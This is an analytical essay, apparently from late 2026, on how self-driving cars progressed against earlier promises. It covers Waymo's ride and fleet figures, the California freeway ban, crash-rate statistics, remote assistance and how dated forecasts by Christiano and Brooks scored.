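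In February 2026 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that the company would pass a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year. If rides had kept doubling every 11 months after March, they would have reached about 880,000 a week by then, so the target required faster growth than in the previous year. Instead, the published figure has hardly moved for eight months. In Alphabet's *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) mentions a new Waymo vehicle but gives no number of rides, and FutureSearch notes that the company left the number out again in October.

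The real number has probably risen. California publishes its own data, which Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, and 50% more than a year earlier. On 1 September the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas had at least 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 or more cars, according to the fleet sizes in Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be

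357,000 × 3,800 / 2,100 ≈ 646,000 a week

Cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy, which would lower the figure. FutureSearch puts the total between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. Herger's estimate is much higher, at around 4 million a month or more than 900,000 a week, but it is based on a figure that is too high. He assumed 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, while all of California averaged only about 288,000 a week in July and August, or roughly 1.3 million a month.

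FutureSearch forecasts that the next figure Alphabet reports, early in 2027, will be about 650,000. It gives a 10% chance that the figure will be above 880,000, and calls one million "highly improbable".

### More cars, and more of them empty

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. They had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. That share is consistent with the ride data, since 4.08 million rides averaging 4.25 miles make 17.3 million miles with a passenger, or 52% of the total.

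Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between customers. A California study found that about 39% of the miles driven for Uber, Lyft and similar services in 2018 were empty, which is close to Waymo's figure for the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that in the third quarter Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas for service. If Waymo was preparing new areas, the empty share should fall as they open. Either way, total mileage is a poor measure of how many people use the service.

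Counts of the places Waymo serves also vary, from 13 to 15. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports Waymo's own mid-November count of 13 operating areas. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, both count 15. Part of the difference is whether San José is counted separately from San Francisco. These totals make the service look more evenly spread than it is. In September, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had about two thirds of the cars, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each.

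### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Popa reports that three of the cars had driven into a freeway construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operation an imminent hazard to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also links this finding to the construction zones. Waymo said the recent encounters on that freeway had caused no injuries or collisions, but it stopped freeway rides everywhere while it reviewed the cars' performance.

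Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only a year before, and had already suspended them once, from May to late July, after its cars drove into construction zones. Within days of the second suspension, it issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other involved cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), but the cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

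A Level 4 service can shrink as well as grow, because its operator or a regulator can tighten its operating limits at any time. Robotaxis were driving on Californian freeways in April and September 2026, but not in June or late November, so whether a forecast that they would be there in 2026 was right depends on the month in which it is checked.

### Plans for the next year

DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion it borrowed in October. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds that the company was aiming for 8,000 by the end of 2026. From June to November, the fleet grew from 3,871 to 4,488, or about 120 cars a month. Reaching 20,000 in the following 13 months would take about 1,200 a month.

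In 2018 Waymo said it might have the same number of cars, 20,000 Jaguars, in service by 2022. The new date is five years later, and the expected number of trips per car has fallen too. The earlier forecast of a million trips a day from 20,000 cars works out to 50 per car per day, while the newer figure of a million a week from 8,000 cars works out to about 18. In late 2026 each car was making at least 16 trips a day.

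Waymo still seems to lose a great deal of money. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses and doesn't publish separate results, so Waymo's share of the loss is unknown. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. According to Brooks, Musk said in October that the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of December, then in November spoke of doubling it, which would have made about 60. Musk also wanted the service to be in six more cities by the end of the year, but Brooks found it in none of them.

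One of the six was Houston, where Tesla was operating by October 2026. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) gives Tesla's service area there as about 250 square miles, roughly as much as Waymo was adding to its own territory in a single week. Area is a poor measure of a taxi service, since a company can serve a large area with very few cars. But Tesla's presence in Houston counts against Brooks's view in January that the company was not on the way to a real service.

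Zoox, which Amazon owns, has built what Ford and General Motors promised, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. It opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and was also carrying passengers in part of San Francisco by the end of that year, free of charge. The cars arrived in small numbers, four years after Ford's promised date and six years after General Motors'. Brooks thought Zoox was about two years behind Waymo and might lack the money to catch up.

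Baidu never sold Wang's self-driving cars to the Chinese public, but it built one of the world's two largest robotaxi services. In August 2022 it began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. In October 2025 it reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, the level Waymo had reached that April. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, were running smaller fleets at the time. Baidu, like Google, came much closer to a working taxi service than to the car or the way of life that executives had described.

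### How many years late?

The table gives the delay for each kind of promise, counted from the date the speaker gave. For robotaxis, the delay ends when a service first opened to any member of the public.

| What arrived, or has yet to arrive | Promised for | Arrived | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working system: rides with a safety driver | 2017 | 2017 | None |
| Working system: driverless rides in suburbs | 2017 | 2020 | 3 years |
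| Working system: driverless rides across a dense city | 2017 | 2024 | 7 years |
| Production: Level 3 car | End of 2020 | March 2021 | 3 months |
| Production: small fleet with no steering wheel or pedals | 2019 to 2021 | 2025 | 4 to 6 years |
| Production: self-driving car on sale to the public | 2020 | Not yet | 6 years so far |
| Wide use | 2020 to 2022 | Not yet | 4 to 6 years so far |

The seven-year delay is a harsh reading of Brin's promise, which did not specify a dense city. For wide use, the final delay will be much longer than the delay so far. If Waymo now provides 600,000 rides a week, doubles that number every 11 months, and offers every ride through Lyft, it would not reach 8 million a week, half of Lyft's total in 2024, until the spring of 2030. Even on those generous assumptions, Zimmer's forecast would come true more than eight years late.

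## Why did driving take longer than recognising images?

Much of the delay in self-driving came from the work needed to get from the error rates of image recognition to the much lower rate at which human drivers have fatal crashes. Microsoft's network won the 2015 ImageNet contest while failing on 3.57% of the photographs, or one in 28. In 2013 Americans drove about 92 million miles for each road death.

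A car's cameras photograph a pedestrian many times a second, so one missed frame rarely matters. If a network missed the pedestrian in 3% of frames and its errors were independent, it would miss three frames in a row about once in 37,000 times (0.03³). But the errors aren't independent, because whatever makes a person hard to recognise in one frame, such as a costume or a low sun, is usually still there in the next. Developers therefore have to find and deal with the unusual cases, and those that remain are rarer and harder to find. Karpathy, who worked on this at Tesla, calls it a "march of nines", meaning the progress from 90% reliability to 99%, then 99.9% and so on.

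### How many miles would prove it?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r. The chance of getting through n miles is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

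To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, n has to be large enough that cars with a rate of r would have only a 5% chance of such a long clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Americans died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. After six years, Google's project had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

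That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars do sometimes kill people, showing that they do so less often than human drivers takes far more driving. For a human rate H and a lower rate λ for the cars, the distance needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gap between the two rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the distance. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths and for reported injuries, which are much more common.

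| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than people's, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Image classifiers are easier to test. The ImageNet organisers needed only 100,000 labelled photographs, and every entrant could use the same ones. No developer could have driven 275 million miles before carrying its first passengers, so even a team with a perfect car in 2016 could not have proved that it was perfect. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would need simulations and other tests, followed by limited pilot services, and that some uncertainty would remain. Waymo broadly followed that course as it slowly expanded from the Phoenix suburbs.

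### What 271 million miles show about injuries

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, both as a number and as a percentage. The counts below are calculated from those two figures. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

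| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The figures in the column for human drivers are the most uncertain. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate, leaving out freeways. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a great deal within a city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that one developer's first test area in San Francisco was safer than the county average, but that after its commercial launch its cars drove on streets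 where people crash over 30% more often than average.

For injury crashes, the researchers also assume that 32% are never reported to the police, which raises the human rate by a factor of 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Removing that correction would reduce the 82% to about 74%, so it can't explain most of the difference.

All of these researchers work for Waymo. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method to account for unreported crashes. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the three researchers could read descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one, and included doubtful cases in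 the cars' crash count.

After exclusions, 64 crashes remained in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for people driving in the same areas. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, it was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was about 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

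The two studies disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo estimates that its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. IIHS's rates give a reduction of 76% for injury crashes and only 35% for crashes of all kinds. Waymo's human benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over five times IIHS's 1.27. Unreported crashes account for a factor of 1.5 of this difference. Much of the rest is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's weighting better matches where its cars drive, but it makes the result depend on a statistical adjustment.

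### What critics dispute

About half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias but add that it may also be a real benefit to the public. The empty cars can't explain the whole result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did.

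Human drivers also tend to have older cars with fewer safety features. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, addressed this by comparing insurance claims from 25 million driverless miles with those from human driving in recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the recent models, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software and the cars keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current version. This matters less than it did, since Waymo drove more than four fifths of the 271 million miles after IIHS's study period ended. But each software release has a much shorter record and can introduce a new fault.

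A group called Impact NYC reports that Waymo has fewer injury crashes overall than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, but a significantly higher rate of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim about serious crashes is wrong. Waymo counts 3 such crashes in 271 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million. For New York's drivers to do better, their rate of deaths and serious injuries combined would have to be lower than the national rate of deaths alone. That would be remarkable even on slow streets, so the report probably compares figures that use different definitions of a serious injury.

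These results also apply only to Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across companies, which shows where driverless cars are relatively strong but not whether they crash less. An older comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), had mileage for Cruise and found that its driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Waymo's results therefore don't show that robotaxis in general are safer than people.

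### Too early to judge deaths

By 2024 the American death rate had risen to 1.20 per 100 million miles, which lowers the RAND minimum to 250 million miles. Waymo has driven further than that, but the formula applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and someone in another car died. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. Human crash statistics also count vehicles that were not at fault, so a fair comparison has to include these crashes.

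The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets. It counts deaths, while the crash studies count vehicles in fatal crashes, and one crash often involves two or more vehicles. In IIHS's data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one vehicle in a fatal crash over the 50 million Waymo miles IIHS studied. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

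Over 271 million miles the same rate gives about six. If Waymo had two, average human drivers would do at least that well with probability

e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 6%

Counting all three crashes in Waymo's category of serious injury or death, the probability is 15%. The evidence therefore leans in Waymo's favour but doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately. Its other evidence is a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation can only test the software in situations that the people who built the simulation thought to reproduce.

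Showing that self-driving cars are as safe as sober drivers would take even more test miles. The average for human drivers includes drunk ones, and Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a tiny share of the miles, the 2013 death rate for sober drivers was about 0.64 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive at least 466 million miles without a death to show that they match that rate.

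### Rare situations and other people's intentions

In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's path wrongly because the pickup wasn't facing the way it was moving. The cars had detected the pickup, so better object recognition alone would not have prevented the crashes.

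Driving requires constant prediction, which ImageNet did not test. Labelling a photograph of a cyclist doesn't require predicting what the cyclist will do next, but a robotaxi passing that cyclist has to predict whether they will swerve. The cyclist may swerve to avoid the opening door of a parked car, or in response to the robotaxi itself. Other drivers also react to the robotaxi, and may give way if it edges forward at a junction.

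The two collisions in Phoenix also show a risk that human drivers don't pose. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one misjudges a vehicle being towed in an unusual way, the others may make the same mistake. The RAND formula doesn't account for this risk because it treats each mile as a separate trial. A single correction can also reach every car, but corrections don't always work. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district recorded about 20 occasions when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it.

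### From hand-built modules to learned driving

In the mid-2010s a self-driving car usually ran a chain of separate programs. One found the vehicles, people and lanes around the car, another predicted where they would move, and a third chose a path and a speed. Neural networks soon took over the first job, while engineers wrote much of the planning as rules and penalties to be balanced. Keeping the programs separate made faults easier to trace, but each program passed on only a summary, such as a box around a pedestrian that didn't record that the person was looking at a phone.

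One obvious approach was to train a network on recordings of good human drivers, much as AlexNet learned from labelled photographs. That method assumes that a mistake on one image doesn't affect the next, which is true when classifying photographs but not when driving. If the car drifts slightly to the left, the network has to handle a view that those drivers rarely saw, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

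Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step of a 1,000-step drive. If it always recovered, it would make one mistake on average. If it never recovered and every later step also went wrong, the expected number of bad steps would be

Σ [1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵗ] ≈ 368, summing over t = 1 to 1,000

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University showed that when a system learns only by imitation, its mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Waymo ran into this problem with ChauffeurNet, a driving network from 2018. Training it to imitate about 60 days of human driving did not make it reliable. It improved when Waymo added artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path, and penalised collisions and leaving the road.

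By the mid-2020s, learned models handled much more of the driving task. Tesla said that version 12 of its driver-assistance software, widely released in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a network trained on video. Waymo now trains a large model that combines sensor data with knowledge from a multimodal language model, then uses it to train smaller networks that are fast enough to run in the car. Waymo still checks the planned path separately, and it uses related models to simulate traffic and to find poor driving in its records.

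Waymo expanded fastest during this change, but large investments in cars and depots came at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the new software helped. Learned driving systems still have trouble in places with different roads and driving habits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes one attempt to adapt them without first recording local drivers.

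### Sensors, maps and cost

A self-driving car has to measure how far away objects are, which the ImageNet competition never required. Most robotaxis do this with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Radar also measures the speed of objects and works better in fog. The cars carry detailed maps of lanes, kerbs and signals too, which reduce what they have to work out while driving but go out of date when a road crew moves the lanes.

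Waymo said in January 2017 that it had cut the cost of a lidar unit by 90%, from about $75,000. Its Jaguars carried 29 cameras and five lidars, and the next generation has 13 cameras and four lidars. Tesla uses only cameras, which is much cheaper. It is still unclear whether that can be as safe, partly because Tesla doesn't publish the mileage needed to compare its robotaxis with Waymo's.

Cheaper sensors don't remove the other costs of a taxi service. Once Flickr's network could recognise birds, the company could run it on every photograph its users uploaded. But Waymo has to buy another car for each additional passenger it wants to carry at busy times, and somebody has to charge, clean and repair that car. These costs help explain the delay between working robotaxis and wide use, but not the years before 2020, when no company had a car it trusted to carry the public without a driver.

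### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation before moving. With so many signals dark, these requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later changed the software to give cars information about power cuts in the area and make them cross dark junctions more decisively.

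The failure came from many cars needing help at once. Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. If 800 cars each request help after every four minutes of driving, they could send up to 200 requests a minute. The queue grows until about 240 cars are waiting, because the other 560 then send only 140 requests a minute. Each car waits nearly two minutes, long enough to block a busy junction. If the cars requested help half as often, the same staff would have almost no queue. A service can therefore work well for months and then fail quickly when an emergency, which makes clear roads especially important, also leads more cars to request help.

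### How often do people help, and is it still Level 4?

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help. In February 2026 it told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time. It had about 3,000 cars then, or 43 for each worker. If each worker helps one car at a time, the average car gets help at most 2.3% of the time, and probably less because staff aren't always busy. Cruise's cars needed help more often. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that they got remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and the company confirmed that this happened every four or five miles.

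A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to safety without a person taking over. Remote staff can still answer its questions or suggest a route, as long as the car controls the steering and braking, but a person who steered it remotely would be driving. Waymo says its staff provide information, and that an outside audit found its programme consistent with industry practice. Federal crash reports can't confirm the staff's role because, as Teoh and colleagues note, the reports use one code for both remote assistance and remote driving.

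Waymo's service therefore counts as Level 4 if Waymo's account is accurate. Reimer, who says "it is not autonomous driving", is using a stricter everyday meaning, as Brooks does. For forecasting costs or jobs, the number of cars per worker is more useful than the label. With one worker for 43 cars, nearly all the labour of driving is already gone, though cleaners, mechanics and roadside crews remain.

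### Why Waymo left the freeways

Mistakes are harder to recover from on freeways than on city streets, even though freeways have no pedestrians, traffic lights or oncoming cars. A car's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and about 60 from 65. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation on a city street can usually stop and request help, but stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous.

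Waymo first withdrew its robotaxis from freeways in May 2026 because of closed construction lanes, as Holt (2026) confirms in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), and changed the software. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones despite the fix, and in November it imposed the ban described in the last section. By then Waymo had freeway service in five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto. Sataua reports that the company is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. California's restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

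A closed lane is hard for several of the reasons that made driving slow to automate. The map is wrong, the cones and signs differ from site to site, and a worker's hand signals may override all of them. But a fleet driving millions of miles a week will come across construction constantly, so the failure also suggests that Waymo opened the service before it had solved a common problem.

None of this appears in the crash figures. Waymo said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and the published comparisons leave out freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who also work for Waymo, have calculated human crash rates for freeways in four states, so a comparison will be possible once the cars have driven enough miles there. Until then, a low injury rate on city streets is weak evidence about safety on freeways, and a regulator who waited for crashes before acting would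 be too late to protect the road crews.

### How much did regulation slow things down?

California requires approval from two agencies before a company can charge for driverless rides in a new area. Waymo (2026) says in its application that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger territory, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. Waymo applied to the second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, about two months later, on 28 January 2026, and added to the application in May. The commission's approval took effect on 14 August, six and a half months after Waymo applied (CPUC, 2026), and service in San Diego opened the next month.

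Delays like this matter to a company's plans for the year, but they can't explain why promises for 2017 to 2021 failed. Arizona demanded much less, and the public still couldn't order a driverless ride there until October 2020. If paperwork had been the main obstacle, companies would have launched full services in the more permissive states while they waited for California. California's permits also suggest that the main obstacle lay elsewhere. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permission to test cars with a driver on board, but only six have received permission to test without one.

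Some newer rules address problems that appeared only once the cars were in use. Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials in California can now declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid, and that the state has set standards for remote staff. Rules like these may slow expansion more in future than in the past, because fleets are now large enough to disrupt a whole city.

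## How did people who made dated bets and predictions about self-driving do?

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. When the deadline came, he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had lost them. Unlike the executives promising self-driving cars at the time, he had no company to promote and stood to lose money if he was wrong. Several other people who weren't selling self-driving cars also made dated predictions about them.

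### Ten cities by July 2023

In April 2016, Christiano thought he had a 60% chance of winning, which gave him an expected profit of 20 cents on each dollar he bet at even odds. He could probably have got better odds from such sceptical opponents, but he wanted to make his position clear and find as many takers as possible. He made a dozen bets, but they all depended on much the same event, so they increased what he could lose without providing a dozen separate tests of his judgement.

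Christiano had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and an hour or two on the forecast itself. He relied mainly on the general argument that seven years is a long time and people are too confident that today's limitations will last. Almost everyone he consulted thought 50% was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that some engineers were privately much more cautious than the industry was in public. By 2018, Christiano also put the chance below 50%.

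By his count, only Phoenix had a service that might have met the terms when the bets fell due. A reader listed eight cities where Cruise was operating, had announced a service or seemed likely to start one. Another replied that Cruise had a waiting list in San Francisco and let many users ride only in half the city, between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Even a generous judge could not have found ten working services, but the two sides might have had reason to dispute the result if the threshold had been three.

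Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. Coverage was defined as the share of days on which the weather allowed the cars to run, multiplied by the share of commute endpoints inside the service area. This requirement was easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it counted endpoints individually and a commute has two. A service that ran on 90% of days and included 60% of endpoints would pass, with 54%. But if homes and workplaces each had a 60% chance of being inside the area, independently of each other, only 36% of commutes would start and finish there, or 32% after allowing for the weather.

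### What should he have said?

Christiano now thinks he should have given the ten cities a 30 to 40% chance. He had too little information to disagree so strongly with people in the field, who may have known about obstacles they couldn't easily explain. He also thinks 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the date depended on things nobody could foresee in 2016, including the pandemic's effect on ride-hailing.

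The table gives the Brier score for each probability at the actual deadline. The last column shows what the same probability would have scored if the deadline had fallen after Waymo opened service in its tenth American city, in February 2026.

| Chance given to ten cities | Deadline in July 2023 | Deadline after the tenth city |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

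Moving the deadline by less than three years reverses the ranking. The last column is a little unfair to the cautious forecasters, who would have given a higher probability for a later date. But it shows how little we can learn from a single result about who judged the question well.

Christiano's claim about 10% and 60% can be checked in another way, by working out the score each forecast should expect. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

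p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If p is 35%, the middle of his revised range, forecasts of 10% and 60% both have an expected score of 0.29, because each is 25 points from p. A forecast of 35% has an expected score of 0.23. This doesn't show that 35% was the right figure. If the real chance was 20%, the sceptics' 10% was much better than Christiano's 60%.

His next forecast was more accurate. In July 2023 a reader asked whether he would make the same bet with a deadline of July 2028, and he said yes. His median estimate was that members of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities in two and a half years, or January 2026. For the stricter version, with half of all commutes, he said three and a half years. He had first written two years and two and a half years, but he changed both within a minute of posting and told readers to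 take that as a sign of how unstable the numbers were.

Waymo opened its tenth city about a month after Christiano's median date. In a 2026 reply to another reader, he counted 11 cities on Waymo's website but thought a few still had waiting lists, so he expected the condition to be met slightly less than three years after his forecast. He wrote that self-driving cars had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016, though the pace was only around his own 20th percentile, presumably meaning that in 2016 he had given about an 80% chance to something faster. The people who won bets against him were right about July 2023, but many of them seem to have expected a much longer wait.

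### "No earlier than"

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who compiled the list of executives' failed promises, has also kept a public record of his own predictions. He co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and used to run MIT's AI laboratory. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050.

Most of Brooks's dates are "no earlier than" dates. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2032 is wrong only if it happens before 2032, so slow progress can't refute it, even if the thing never happens. The same is true of "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050. A prediction with a "by" date is wrong if the thing happens late or never, and a prediction with both kinds of date can be wrong either way. Only one of the 18 predictions in Brooks's table on self-driving,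 electric and flying cars has a "by" date.

| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | No earlier than 2021 | None |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Waymo near Phoenix from 2020, Cruise in San Francisco from 2022; Brooks counts neither |
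| Such taxis across larger areas of ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo reached ten cities in February 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 13 to 15 places |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | Something close in San Francisco since 2024; Brooks does not count it |
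| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | None |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Below 8.5% in 2025 |

(One copy of the 2018 post gives 2022 instead of 2021 for the taxis with fixed stops, but this doesn't change any verdict.)

The prediction about electric cars shows how easily a "no earlier than" date can count as correct. Brooks says that people called him a pessimist in 2018 for choosing 2027. By January 2025 he thought he had been "way too optimistic", since sales were growing much too slowly. The date is still correct as a "no earlier than" prediction, though it would have been badly wrong as a best guess. Brooks now also considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but expects to be able to mark them as "not wrong".

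Brooks partly allows for this in his colour scheme. In his 2023 scorecard, he marks correct predictions in green, those that were too pessimistic in red and those that were too optimistic in blue. He may also use a paler blue for a "no earlier than" date that passed years ago without the event happening. Readers can therefore see where he expected progress too soon, although the prediction still counts as correct.

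Brooks wrote that ten cities would not have driverless taxis before 2025. This earliest date was useful because many people in 2018 expected them sooner. Christiano had originally thought ten cities would probably have them by mid-2023. Waymo reached its tenth city 14 months after the start of 2025. Brooks was right about the pace, and right that services would start in small areas and spread slowly. However, he also had in mind cars that people would drive at other times, which Waymo's are not.

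Brooks gives no probabilities, so his predictions have no Brier scores. Suppose that "no earlier than" means a 5% chance of the event happening sooner. If all four of the taxi predictions in the table are correct, they score 0.0025, which is close to perfect. If the one about free choice of pick-up point has failed, the average is

(3 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 4 ≈ 0.23

That is only slightly better than saying 50% to everything. His record on driverless taxis therefore depends heavily on one disputed case.

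### Did San Francisco get there eight years early?

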